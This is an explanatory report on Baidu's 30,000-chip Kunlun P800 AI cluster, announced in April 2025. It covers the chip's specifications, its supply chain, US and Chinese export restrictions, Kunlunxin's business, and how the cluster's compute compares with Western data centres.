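# Baidu's 30,000-chip Kunlun P800 cluster

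## What did Baidu announce, and what is the Kunlun P800?

On 25 April 2025 Robin Li, Baidu's founder and chief executive, announced that the company had switched on a cluster of 30,000 Kunlun P800 chips. He was speaking in Wuhan at Create, Baidu's annual developer conference. The P800 is the third generation of Baidu's own AI processors, which it has worked on since 2011. Baidu is a Chinese internet company best known for its search engine, and it also sells cloud computing and develops a family of large AI models named ERNIE (Wenxin in Chinese).

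The day's announcements focused more on applications and language models than on chips. TechNode's *Baidu unveils big bets on AI apps and affordable models* (2025) reported a speech about applications and the launch of two cheap new models, ERNIE 4.5 Turbo and ERNIE X1 Turbo. Li told the audience that "without apps, models and chips are worthless," according to a Reuters story that the Pakistani broadcaster Samaa TV carried.

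### The wording of the announcement

English reports that Baidu had "illuminated" the cluster used a literal translation of the Chinese *dianliang*, to light up, which engineers use for powering up new hardware. Samaa TV explained it as switching the cluster on and preparing it for training tasks, and TMTPost's *Baidu Activates Kunlun Chip Cluster Capable of Training DeepSeek-Like AI Models* (2025) has nearly the same explanation. So Li was announcing that the cluster was ready, which doesn't mean that Baidu had already trained anything on it.

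Li said the cluster could support training "DeepSeek-like" models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Alternatively, a thousand customers could share it, each fine-tuning a smaller model whose parameters number in the billions. DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company whose chatbot had become a worldwide success that winter. Its V3 and R1 models have 671 billion parameters each.

A model's parameters are the numbers inside it that determine its output. Training sets them from data, which takes weeks or months for a large model. Fine-tuning adjusts a finished model with far less data, for example to fit it to a bank's customer service. Inference is running the finished model for users. All three are done on accelerators, which are processors suited to neural network arithmetic. Chinese sources count accelerators in "cards", and here one card is one chip. A cluster is a large number of accelerators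 on a shared network, which can work together on one job or split into groups that work on many.

The model sizes in Li's claims may be mistranslated. Chinese speakers count large numbers in units of a hundred million (*yi*), so ten *yi* is one billion and a hundred *yi* is ten billion, and a translator can easily render either as "billions". Roadshowing's *Create2025百度AI开发者大会*, a set of machine-translated minutes of the event, doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because it gives no model sizes and mentions only "the training needs of large-scale AI models" as something the cluster can handle. The size in the first claim is probably right, because the comparison with DeepSeek establishes the order of magnitude. The size in the second could be off by a factor of ten, which would greatly change the amount of work involved.

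Baidu does not appear to have said that the cluster trained either of the models it launched that day. Roadshowing's minutes cover the models and the cluster without connecting them. The Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk described X1 Turbo as a reasoning model that builds on 4.5 Turbo, and reported that Li credited the improvements to better model structure and training methods, with no mention of hardware. The timing also suggests that the new cluster did not play a large role. Chang and Chen pointed out in *Baidu cuts AI costs, takes swipe at DeepSeek's 'slow and expensive' model* that the two Turbo models were enhanced versions of models Baidu had released in March, so most of the original training must have finished before Baidu declared the 30,000 chips ready. Baidu may still have used some P800 chips for training, since it had a smaller cluster running from February.

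### Three generations of Kunlun chips

The usual measure of an accelerator is its peak speed in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers it can do per second. A teraFLOP/s is a trillion FLOP/s. Peak speed depends on the precision, which is the number of binary digits (bits) the chip uses for each number, because the same chip does more operations per second on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones. The figures below are for 16-bit numbers unless stated otherwise.

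Baidu started its chip work in 2011 with FPGAs, chips whose circuits an engineer can reconfigure after manufacture. They are slower than chips with a fixed design but much cheaper to experiment with. According to NetEase's *Baidu Pushes Into AI Chip Development as Large Models Drive Demand*, Baidu used them to speed up speech recognition and AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. The growth of recommendation systems then led Baidu to design its own chip.

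The first Kunlun chip followed in 2018. Baidu used more than 20,000 of them in its search engine and its voice assistant, Xiaodu, according to GMT Eight's *Baidu's AI Ace Kunlunxin Prepares For Hong Kong IPO* (2025). TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart and sells its analysis, has examined all three generations. Its *Baidu Kunlun1-T AI Processor*, an analysis of the first chip's packaging, lists a top speed of 260 trillion operations per second and 16 gigabytes of memory, which the chip can read at 512 gigabytes per second.

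The second generation went into mass production in 2021, with the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC making the silicon on a 7-nanometre process. TechInsights' *Baidu Kunlun II A2S1CAXGA SoC Packaging Quick Look Analysis* lists the chip at 128 teraFLOP/s, twice the speed of the first, at lower power. That would put the first chip at 64 teraFLOP/s, well below 260 trillion operations, presumably because the larger figure counts simpler operations at lower precision.

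In April 2021 Baidu turned its chip department into a separate company, Kunlunxin, and brought in outside investors. GMT Eight reported a valuation of 13 billion yuan, with Baidu keeping 59.45% of the shares. Kunlunxin has since filed confidentially to list its shares in Hong Kong, and TrendForce's *China AI Chipmakers Step Up Hong Kong IPO with Baidu Kunlunxin Filing* (2026) reports that it will remain a Baidu subsidiary after the listing. The chips Baidu calls "self-developed" were therefore designed by a company it controls.

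### The P800

The first Kunlun chip served Baidu's own data centres, and the second targeted business customers. Kunlunxin designed the P800 for large AI models. TechInsights' *Baidu Kunlunxin P800 AI Accelerator Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2026) lists it at 345 teraFLOP/s, about 2.7 times its predecessor's figure, and places it alongside Huawei's Ascend 910B and Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020. The 345 teraFLOP/s figure is probably the rated peak, because a floorplan analysis maps a chip's layout and doesn't measure its speed in use.

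No training run reaches the chips' peak speed, because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. A run's utilisation is the share of peak speed that goes into useful model arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, for example, a P800 would deliver 138 teraFLOP/s. Baidu gave no utilisation figure for the cluster in April, though it matters about as much as the number of chips.

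The P800's memory capacity is less certain. In a statement that the Chinese semiconductor site Laoyaoba reported in February 2025, Kunlunxin said the chip had 20% to 50% more memory than comparable mainstream chips, which it did not name. It also said that one machine with eight P800s could run a 671-billion-parameter model at 8-bit precision. At one byte per parameter, the model's parameters take up 671 gigabytes, so each chip needs roughly 84 gigabytes for them, plus room for some working data. The larger version of the A100 has 80 gigabytes. If Kunlunxin was comparing the P800 with that chip, 20% more would be 96 gigabytes, which is consistent with this estimate.

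Kunlunxin also said that 32 machines, with eight chips each (256 in total), were enough for "full-parameter" training of a DeepSeek model, meaning training that can change every parameter and not just a small add-on. This claim is about fitting the job into the chips' memory. Training needs several times more memory than inference because the chips must store corrections and running averages for every parameter. Kunlunxin did not say how long such a run would take, and it spoke of continued training and fine-tuning of existing models, which take far less computing than training a model from scratch.

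The chip comes in two versions. In both, the processor and its memory sit side by side on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon that carries the wiring between them. In *Baidu Kunlunxin P800 AI Accelerator Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2026), TechInsights found one version with a Chinese-made interposer and another that uses Samsung's packaging technology. The two are pin-compatible, so either fits the same circuit board. A second supplier is useful to a company facing US export controls. The term "self-developed" therefore refers to the chip's design, not necessarily its manufacture.

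Baidu said that Chinese banks and internet companies had adopted the P800 by the time of the conference. Roadshowing's minutes list China Merchants Bank, which used it for customer service and data analysis. A newer Kunlun chip, the M100, was on the market by November 2026, according to Eastmoney's *百度明年上市1024卡超节点，称支持五万亿参数模型训练* (2026), but Baidu aims it at inference. The M300, for both training and inference, is due in 2027.

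### From 10,000 chips to 30,000

The April cluster had a forerunner. On 5 February 2025 Kunlunxin announced that it had lit up a cluster of 10,000 P800 chips, and it promised one of 30,000 soon. Laoyaoba described a cluster of 10,000 as the "admission ticket" to the next round of competition in large models. The ticket came late. Liang and Li, in *Baidu expands AI compute power with 3rd-gen Kunlun 10,000-GPU cluster deployment*, reported for the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes that the cluster began operating nearly a year behind schedule. (Their name for it, the "Wanka cluster", is not a brand: *wan ka* is Chinese for ten thousand cards.)

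The day after that announcement, Kunlunxin said it had adapted its software to eight versions of DeepSeek's models, for training and inference. Li probably chose DeepSeek as his point of comparison in April because every potential customer knew DeepSeek, and Kunlunxin had already spent the winter making its chips work with DeepSeek's models.

The two announcements came eleven weeks apart. Tripling the number of chips in that time is quick for a project that had just slipped by most of a year, but Baidu may have added only 20,000 chips rather than 30,000. The timeline in Caixin Global's *Baidu Unveils Ambitious AI Chip Roadmap, Targeting 1 Million-Card Cluster by 2030* (2025) treats the April cluster as an expansion of the February one. However, that timeline is an AI-generated summary, and Kunlunxin's February promise is equally consistent with a separate cluster.

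Baidu also launched two "supernodes" in April, one with 32 P800 chips and one with 64. A supernode is a group of accelerators with especially fast links between them, so they work almost as one machine. According to a Reuters story on LexisNexis, the reason for building them is that a maker with weaker chips can make up some of the difference by linking more of them tightly together. The approach particularly suits DeepSeek's "mixture of experts" models, which consist of many sub-networks, the experts, and send each piece of text through only a few of them. The experts sit on different chips, so data constantly crosses between chips. A 64-chip supernode keeps much more of that traffic on fast links than an ordinary eight-chip machine does.

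Baidu presented the 30,000-chip cluster and these supernodes as separate items. Since the supernodes were only just launching, most of the cluster's chips were probably in ordinary machines.

### What Baidu left out

Baidu did not say where the cluster was, whether all 30,000 chips were on one site, or how much power it used. Roadshowing's minutes mention a "super-large-scale high-performance network" and energy-saving design, but don't give the link speed, how the machines are connected or how much energy is saved. The minutes also describe the cluster as China's first domestically developed one of its size, and zhangxinyue (2025) repeated this in TMTPost. Outsiders can do little to test the claim without more detail.

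The most important detail missing from the announcement is whether all 30,000 chips could work on a single training job. Neither of Li's two claims requires this. If a thousand customers share the cluster, they get an average of 30 chips each, or fewer than four ordinary machines, and run separate jobs. Kunlunxin had already said in February that training a DeepSeek-like model could fit on 256 chips. Training one from scratch in a reasonable time would take far more, but a cluster that ran several jobs of a few thousand chips each would still match Li's description.

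Running all the chips as one job is much harder. In a typical large training run, the chips exchange results at every step, so one failed or slow chip can delay all the others. NetEase said that a system of a few thousand chips can tolerate 98% stability, but at tens of thousands even a minor disruption can bring down the whole system.

In December 2025, GMT Eight reported that the 30,000-chip cluster had achieved 99.5% effective training time, which is the share of total time in which training makes progress. It also reported more than 96% "linear scaling", which compares the cluster's speed with what it would reach if every added chip contributed fully. Both would be excellent results for a single job on 30,000 chips. But GMT Eight, which was writing about Kunlunxin's plans for a stock-market listing, gave no source for the figures. It also did not say how many chips the test used, which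 matters because 96% scaling is much easier to achieve on 1,000 chips than on 30,000.

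## Why did Baidu use its own chips?

Baidu used its own chips mainly because the US government had stopped it from buying better ones. Nvidia's accelerators are faster, and most AI developers write their software for them. But by the time Li spoke in Wuhan, US export controls (rules that require a licence to sell certain goods abroad) had kept Nvidia's best chips out of China for two and a half years. Baidu also had its own chips to use instead, because its chip programme was more than a decade old when the controls began.

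### The US rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued its first rules on AI chips on 7 October 2022. A chip needed a licence for China if it passed both of two thresholds, one for speed and one for how fast it could exchange data with other chips. The speed measure was a chip's peak teraFLOP/s multiplied by the number of bits in each number, and the limit was 4,800. Nvidia's A100 does 312 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits, which gives 4,992. Nvidia responded by slowing the links on its chips to below the second threshold and selling the results in China as the A800 and H800, which needed no licence.

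On 17 October 2023 the bureau closed that gap by dropping the data-exchange threshold. On Baidu's earnings call the next month, Li said the company had enough chips in reserve to keep improving ERNIE for another year or two. The 30,000-chip cluster came seventeen months after that call.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was slow enough to fit under the new limits. It does 148 teraFLOP/s, less than half the P800's rated speed, though its fast memory makes it good at inference. According to a regulatory filing by Nvidia, the US government told the company on 9 April 2025 that the H20 would need a licence too, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments.

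Kunlunxin had already promised a 30,000-chip cluster in February, before the H20 decision, so only the earlier rules could have been a reason for building it. The H20 decision made the cluster more newsworthy when Baidu announced it on 25 April.

### The reversals, and Beijing's refusal

The H20 ban lasted about three months. Its reversal in July 2025 let Nvidia and AMD resume sales to China (TechInsights, 2025). In December, President Trump said Nvidia could also sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering applications for it case by case. The H200's peak speed is almost three times the P800's.

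By then the Chinese government was the bigger obstacle. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20. Liu reported in *China Is Slowly but Surely Breaking Free From Nvidia* that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, bought more Nvidia chips than any other Chinese company in 2025 because it feared the US would cut off supply. Chinese regulators then blocked ByteDance from using Nvidia chips.

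The situation was much the same in August 2026. ServerNews' *Baidu полагается на производство ИИ-чипов Kunlunxin на фоне запретов США* (2026) reported that the US was allowing Nvidia to sell, but Beijing had blocked all purchases by Chinese companies. Nvidia told investors that it expected no revenue from China and had no confidence that the country would let any of its chips in. So Baidu's reason for using Kunlun chips has partly changed since the announcement. In April 2025, US rules kept it from getting Nvidia's best chips, and by 2026 the Chinese government was also blocking purchases.

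### Who makes the P800?

Kunlunxin designs its chips but relies on a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, to manufacture them. The foundry produces the die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the die and supply it with data. Packaging then joins the die and the memory into one component. US rules can apply to all of this work even when it is done in Asia. *Further Chip Restrictions on China* explains that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC has to follow US export policy because it uses American chipmaking equipment, and that Samsung is also subject to US restrictions.

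Samsung made the first Kunlun chip and TSMC made the second. Baidu appears to have returned to Samsung for the P800. The best evidence is a Financial Times investigation from April 2025, which Shaik (2025) summarised in *Samsung's AI chip business now depends on Chinese firms more than ever*. Samsung reportedly manufactured the P800, supplied its HBM, and in 2024 sold Kunlunxin more than three years' supply of dies. The newspaper's sources for the sale were unnamed people familiar with the matter. Samsung declined to discuss its customers and said that it "strictly complies" with US export rules.

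TechInsights' teardown fits this account, since one of the two versions of the P800 uses Samsung's packaging. It isn't proof, because one company can package a die that another made.

The manufacturing process is less clear. A Korean industry report, *Samsung Electronics boosts foundry utilization with increased production orders*, says Samsung is mass-producing AI chips for Baidu on its 4-nanometre process, but it doesn't name the P800. The P800's speed gives some reason to doubt that it is one of those chips. Nvidia's A100 is nearly as fast on an older 7-nanometre process, while the H100, on a 4-nanometre-class process, is almost three times as fast as the P800. Either the P800 has an unusually small or slow die for a 4-nanometre chip, or Samsung made it on an older process.

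Samsung's sale of the chips to China also raises a legal question. At 345 teraFLOP/s and 16 bits, the P800 scores 5,520 on the US speed measure, above the limit of 4,800. The rules cover chips that foreign factories make with American tools, so a shipment to China in 2024 would ordinarily have needed a licence. Samsung may have had one, or the dies may have had a lower rating when it sold them. Neither Samsung nor Baidu has publicly explained the sale.

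### How the supply narrowed

Foreign foundries became much harder for Chinese chip designers to use at the end of 2024. That November, TSMC notified AI chip companies in mainland China that it would suspend production of their chips at 7 nanometres and below. TechNode's *Samsung joins TSMC to halt supply of sub 7nm chips to China* (2024), citing Taiwan's Economic Daily News, reported that Samsung had sent its mainland clients a similar notice, though Samsung declined to comment. In December the US restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China, and in January 2025 it told foundries to presume that any advanced processor die was a restricted AI chip unless they could show otherwise.

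Akihabara News' *Samsung Halts Supply of AI Chips to Baidu* reports that Samsung stopped packaging Kunlun chips on 22 January. The article gives no source or year, so it is weak evidence, but the date would fit 2025, a week after the foundry rule. Such a halt would also help explain why the P800 comes in two versions. If Kunlunxin had a large stock of dies and could no longer send them to Samsung, it would have needed a Chinese company to package them.

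Baidu had hoped for much better chips from Samsung. TrendForce's *Samsung-Baidu 2nm Chip Deal Reportedly Stalls Amid U.S.-China Tensions* (2025) relays a report in the Korean newspaper Sedaily that Samsung planned to mass-produce accelerators for Baidu in 2025, using its own 2-nanometre process and HBM. The talks stalled after Trump took office. The plan is hard to reconcile with the notice that Samsung reportedly sent in November 2024, because if Samsung had stopped 7-nanometre work for Chinese AI companies, it could hardly promise Baidu 2-nanometre chips. Perhaps the two sides kept talking in the hope of a licence.

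Other Chinese customers also pulled back from Samsung as US pressure grew, and some abandoned projects shortly before mass production, according to Wang and Fan's *Samsung foundry hit by China pullbacks in 2025, eyes late-year stabilization*. In July 2025, Samsung forecast that its quarterly operating profit would fall by more than half. It blamed its chip division's weak result on an inventory write-down and US restrictions on AI chips for China, according to Fortune's *Samsung projects a 56% plunge in operating profit* (2025).

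Baidu named no manufacturer when it presented its five-year chip roadmap in November 2025, as Chen and Wang's *Samsung vanishes from Baidu's AI chip roadmap amid rising geopolitical tensions* pointed out. The AI-generated summary of Caixin Global's report from the same week mentions "flexible overseas production", which suggests that Baidu had not moved all production to China. The main domestic option is SMIC, China's largest foundry. SMIC can make 7-nanometre chips, but Asia Business Daily's *Technology Blockade Below 7nm* described it in late 2024 as still limited in scale and efficiency.

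Memory may be an even harder problem. No Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November 2026, according to Downing (2026) in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*. The memory maker CXMT is probably the closest. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* reports that CXMT has started trial production of HBM3E, a recent type of HBM, and could reach mass production in 2027.

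If the Financial Times account is right, the P800's design is Chinese, but its die and memory are Korean, and the packaging is Chinese in one of its two versions. That would make the chip self-developed but not "fully domestic". Baidu's supply is limited because it can't order more dies from Samsung whenever it likes. The three years' supply bought in 2024 should last until about 2027, or run out sooner if Kunlunxin has sold chips faster than it expected.

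### Kunlun among Chinese chips

Huawei is the largest Chinese maker of AI accelerators, and its Ascend line is Kunlun's main rival. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, based on a Bloomberg story, reports that Huawei plans to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly double the previous year's output. At that rate, Huawei would make 30,000 chips, the number in Baidu's cluster, in under three weeks.

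Huawei and the chip designer Cambricon are on US trade blacklists, and according to Caixin Global's summary, both have moved entirely to Chinese suppliers. Baidu kept access to foreign factories for longer, which was an advantage while it lasted. Baidu may now be behind in the queue at SMIC, which already makes Huawei's chips.

T-Head, Alibaba's chip subsidiary, ranks second among Chinese suppliers by number of chips shipped, according to Eastmoney. Like Kunlunxin, it belongs to a large internet company, and investors have similar doubts about it because they don't know how many of its chips go to customers other than Alibaba.

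Baidu ships fewer chips than T-Head but looks stronger in rented computing. 3DTested's *China's GPU cloud consolidates around Baidu and Huawei* cites a report by the consultancy Frost & Sullivan that puts Baidu and Huawei's combined share of China's "GPU cloud" market above 70%. The report counts only cloud services that run on Chinese-designed chips, so it leaves out all the computing that Chinese companies rent on Nvidia hardware.

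### Customers and the planned listing

Kunlunxin's outside business has grown quickly since the announcement. In August 2025 China Mobile, the state-owned phone company, chose servers with Kunlun chips in a central purchasing contest. Yicai Global's *Baidu to Launch Next-Gen AI Chip Next Year* called the win a major step for Chinese AI chips in large infrastructure projects, and ServerNews put the order at more than 1 billion yuan. Eastmoney reported that Baidu had sold more than 30 Kunlun clusters by November 2026, but didn't give their sizes. Dou Shen, the executive vice-president who runs Baidu's cloud business, had said in May that several of the P800 clusters delivered since 2025 had 10,000 chips.

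Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, is also a customer. Reuters reported in June 2026 that ByteDance was considering Kunlun chips, but ByteDance has denied having a purchasing deal with Kunlunxin.

Sources disagree about whether Baidu is still Kunlunxin's main customer. The Straits Times' *Baidu's AI chip unit Kunlunxin targets $64.6 billion Hong Kong IPO* (2026), a Reuters story, says that Kunlunxin mainly supplies its parent. The same month, people at Kunlunxin told a Chinese newspaper that sales to outsiders had overtaken supply to Baidu. The two accounts may cover different periods, and Kunlunxin has an interest in looking independent as it prepares to sell shares. A prospectus should settle the matter, but Kunlunxin hasn't published one.

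Estimates of what Kunlunxin is worth have risen faster than its sales:

- In December 2025 Bloomberg's *Baidu Is Said to Weigh Hong Kong IPO for AI Chip Unit* (2025) gave a valuation of at least $3 billion.
- The same month Chang and Li reported in DigiTimes that the bank Macquarie put it at $28 billion, and that JPMorgan expected Baidu's chip sales to grow sixfold in 2026, to about $1.1 billion.
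- In June 2026 the technology site The Information reported a target of $50 billion for the listing, which is about 45 times JPMorgan's sales forecast.

The Information also reported that Kunlunxin had asked investors to buy chips worth three to seven times as much as the shares they wanted. Reuters could not immediately verify this. If it is true, some of the company's sales would be a poor guide to demand for its chips. By November the listing had made no visible progress. Baidu denied market rumours about it but said it could not give details because the filing was confidential.

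### The roadmap

Besides the M100 and M300, Baidu's November 2025 roadmap included a new "N" series of chips in 2029 and a cluster of one million Kunlun chips by 2030. The M100 arrived on schedule, and in September 2026 it was added to an official list of AI chips certified as secure and reliable, which helps with sales to government bodies. Baidu has also brought the first N-series chips forward to 2028.

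The largest change is to the supernodes, which had at most 64 chips in April 2025. Eastmoney's *百度加快布局推理芯片* (2026) reports that a version with 1,024 chips will go on sale in 2027, a year earlier than Baidu had planned for a machine of that class. It has eight cabinets with 128 chips each, and people familiar with the product say it will use the M300. The chips communicate over optical fibre rather than copper. Baidu says one such system can support training a model with 5 trillion parameters, and that its newest network design can join up to 500,000 chips in a cluster, half its target for 2030.

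These are plans, and Baidu hasn't published the M300's specifications or said who will make it. A million chips is more than 30 times the size of the 2025 cluster, and neither SMIC nor any Chinese memory maker is known to have the spare capacity to supply that many.

### Did the controls help or hold back Chinese chips?

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls a failure and said they had spurred Chinese companies to develop faster. Nvidia loses sales because of the controls, so Huang has an interest in making this argument, but many people with no such interest agree with him.

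Kunlun's history only partly supports this view. Baidu was mass-producing the chip's second generation a year before the controls began, so they didn't create the chip. They did much more to increase demand for it. Dou told investors in August 2026 that AI chips would probably stay scarce in China for some time, and that customers were increasingly looking for good Chinese ones. China Mobile and Tencent would have had less reason to buy Kunlun chips if they could have bought any Nvidia chip they wanted. But Beijing's refusal to allow Nvidia purchases has also increased demand, and it has probably been the stronger influence since the US reopened sales.

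Others argue that the controls limit the number and quality of chips China can make. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. The figures in the Bloomberg story imply about 300,000, so Kessler's estimate was probably too low. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) identified HBM as the bottleneck and pointed to the importance of "die banks", stocks of finished dies that a company can draw on after its supplier stops producing for it.

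Kunlun fits this second view better. Kunlunxin seems to have its own die bank. It lost a route to 2-nanometre chips that would have put it several generations ahead of the P800, and no Chinese company yet mass-produces the memory it needs. Dou's remark about scarcity also supports this view, because a shortage that brings Kunlunxin customers limits how many it can serve.

The two views are compatible, since one is mostly about demand and the other about supply. So far, supply has limited Kunlun more than demand has. That would change if the M300 arrived in large numbers in 2027 with Chinese dies and memory, because Baidu would then have a substitute that US rules could restrict much less.

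## How large was it beside Western clusters?

Baidu's 30,000 chips had about the same peak speed as 10,500 Nvidia H100s, the chip in most of the large Western clusters of spring 2025. The largest of those clusters was 19 times as powerful as Baidu's. Baidu's cluster was still big enough to train a model like DeepSeek's in a couple of weeks, mainly because that model needed so little computing.

### Converting P800s into H100s

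The sum needs only the number of chips and their peak speeds. At TechInsights' rating of 345 teraFLOP/s for each P800, the cluster's peak is:

30,000 × 345 × 10¹² ≈ 1.04 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

An H100 peaks at about 989 teraFLOP/s at the same 16-bit precision. One P800 therefore has about 0.35 times the peak speed of an H100, and 30,000 of them equal roughly 10,500 H100s, or what analysts call H100-equivalents. This measure puts clusters of different chips on one scale, but it doesn't account for how much of its rated speed each chip delivers in practice.

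### Could it train a DeepSeek-like model?

A rule of thumb gives the amount of computing that a training run needs:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word in the training text. For each token, each active parameter takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Only the active parameters count, because a mixture-of-experts model leaves the rest idle. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). That gives:

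6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

If all of Baidu's chips worked on this one job at 30% utilisation, they would finish in about 12 days. They would need 9 days at 40% utilisation and 18 at 20%.

The rule puts training compute at 222 billion FLOP per token, close to DeepSeek's own figure of 250 billion in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). The difference is probably because the rule ignores attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. Using the higher figure adds a day and a half to the 12 days.

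The 30% is an assumption, but DeepSeek's run offers a rough check. Its main training stage took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100. That works out to about 35% of the 16-bit peak. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits, where the chip is twice as fast, so 30% would be a respectable result for a P800 working at 16 bits.

DeepSeek had 2,048 of those H800s and took a little under two months to do the job. Baidu's cluster had five times the H800s' combined peak speed, so Li's comparison set a modest standard for raw computing power. Export controls were part of the reason DeepSeek's cluster was so small. Zhao and colleagues designed a network that could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but they say "policy and regulatory constraints" kept DeepSeek from installing more.

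Li's other phrase, "hundreds of billions of parameters", covers a much wider range of difficulty. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, fewer than V3, but it is a dense model, so it uses all of them for every token. Zhao and colleagues put its training compute at 2,448 billion FLOP per token, almost ten times V3's. Baidu's cluster would need about four and a half months to train it on the same 14.8 trillion tokens at 30% utilisation. A company could do that, but it would occupy the whole cluster for much of a year's development.

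These times also cover only one successful run. DeepSeek's published total leaves out its earlier research and trial runs, and any developer starting from scratch on unfamiliar chips would need plenty of both.

The claim that a thousand customers could fine-tune at once is also plausible. A customer with an average share of 30 chips might fine-tune a model with 7 billion parameters on a billion tokens, which is a fairly large fine-tuning job. By the rule, this would take 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about four hours at 30% utilisation. Even if Li meant models ten times as large, the job would take less than two days.

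### The Western clusters

Most of the figures below are estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI computing. It estimates the capacity of large data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. The Meta figure comes from Mark Zuckerberg, who told investors that the company was training its Llama 4 models on a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta is using more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 AI GPUs*.

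| Cluster or site | Date | Chips | H100-equivalents | Multiple of Baidu's cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, Kunlun P800 | April 2025 | 30,000 | 10,500 | 1 |
| Meta, Llama 4 cluster | by spring 2025 | over 100,000 | over 100,000 | about 10 |
| Microsoft, Project Osmium (for OpenAI) | March 2025 | no count given | 150,000 | 14 |
| xAI, Colossus 1 | February 2025 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 19 |
| Amazon, New Carlisle (for Anthropic) | late 2026 | no count given | 818,000 | 78 |
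| Oracle, Stargate Abilene (for OpenAI) | late 2026 | no count given | 1,019,000 | 97 |
| SpaceXAI, Colossus 2 | late 2026 | at least 440,000 | 1,475,000 | 141 |
| SpaceXAI, Colossus 2, **planned** | early 2027 | no count given | 1,824,000 | 174 |
| Meta, Hyperion, **planned** | 2028 | no count given | 3,700,000 | 354 |

The two Colossus sites have the firmest numbers because their owner, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (called xAI in 2025), disclosed the chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory but the same peak speed. For the newer site, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* uses SpaceX's filing for its stock-market listing, which describes 220,000 chips in two clusters and at least 220,000 more in the next expansion. The total in the table is more recent than the filing's count, so the site probably has more chips now.

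The other estimates are rougher. Epoch AI expects that, 80% of the time, its capacity figures are within a factor of 1.3 of the truth for record-holding sites and within a factor of 1.5 for other sites. Errors of that size wouldn't change the comparison with Baidu. Even Google's data centre in Papillion, Nebraska, which held the record in August 2024 and lost it within a month, had 80,000 H100-equivalents, nearly eight times as many as Baidu's cluster.

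The 19-fold gap equals a little more than three years of growth in the speed of the largest systems. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compiled data on about 500 systems and found that the speed of the leading ones had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2019. On that trend, the world's largest system in early 2022 would have been about as powerful as Baidu's cluster.

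Growth has since sped up, and Epoch AI estimates that the record for a single site has doubled roughly every seven months since August 2024. Baidu wants a cluster of a million Kunlun chips by 2030. If they were all P800s, they would amount to about 350,000 H100-equivalents, less than a quarter of what Colossus 2 already has. Baidu will presumably use faster chips by then, but the Western sites will have grown as well.

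### Why chip counts and peak speeds mislead

Baidu's cluster was much further behind its rivals in computing power than in number of chips. It had almost a third as many chips as Meta's 100,000-chip cluster, but only a tenth of the computing power. Chip counts are also a poor measure of progress over time. Summit, an American government supercomputer that led the field in 2019, had 27,648 Nvidia chips, nearly as many as Baidu's cluster, but was about a third as fast. One of the newer chips in Colossus 2 has about as much computing power as seven P800s.

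H100-equivalents correct for this, but they treat a chip's peak speed as if nothing else mattered.

Nvidia's H20 has about a seventh of the H100's raw speed, but Pilz and colleagues note that its fast memory lets it run finished models about as well on some workloads. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same example to show where H100-equivalents fail as a measure. They work better for training, which depends more on arithmetic. Baidu's announcement gave no memory speed for the P800, so the figure of 10,500 H100-equivalents is a poor guide to how many users the cluster could serve.

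**Links between chips.** An H800 counts as one H100-equivalent, though Nvidia cut its links to other chips in the same machine from the H100's 900 gigabytes per second to 400. DeepSeek had to design V3 around the slower links. Each token goes to eight of the model's 256 specialised experts, which could sit on eight different machines, and the network between machines is about four times slower than the links inside one. DeepSeek therefore restricted each token to experts on at most four machines. The software sends the token's data to each machine once, then passes it between chips over the faster internal links. Even so, communication took up as many as 20 of each chip's 132 processing units during training. Without link speeds for the P800, outsiders can't tell how much of its peak performance is lost to communication. Poor networking can be fixed, and Pilz and colleagues put the cost of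 an upgrade at 10–20% of the price of the whole system.

The comparison depends on how fast the P800 computes with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of 16-bit ones. DeepSeek trained V3 largely in 8 bits, and in tests on two smaller models the loss of accuracy was under 0.25%. An H100's peak speed doubles to 1,979 teraFLOP/s at 8 bits, and Epoch AI uses that figure for its H100-equivalents. Baidu's cluster is still worth 10,500 H100s if the P800's speed also doubles, but only about 5,200 if it doesn't increase at all. Kunlunxin has advertised 8-bit precision for running DeepSeek's models, but that doesn't establish that the chip can train in 8 bits at twice the speed.

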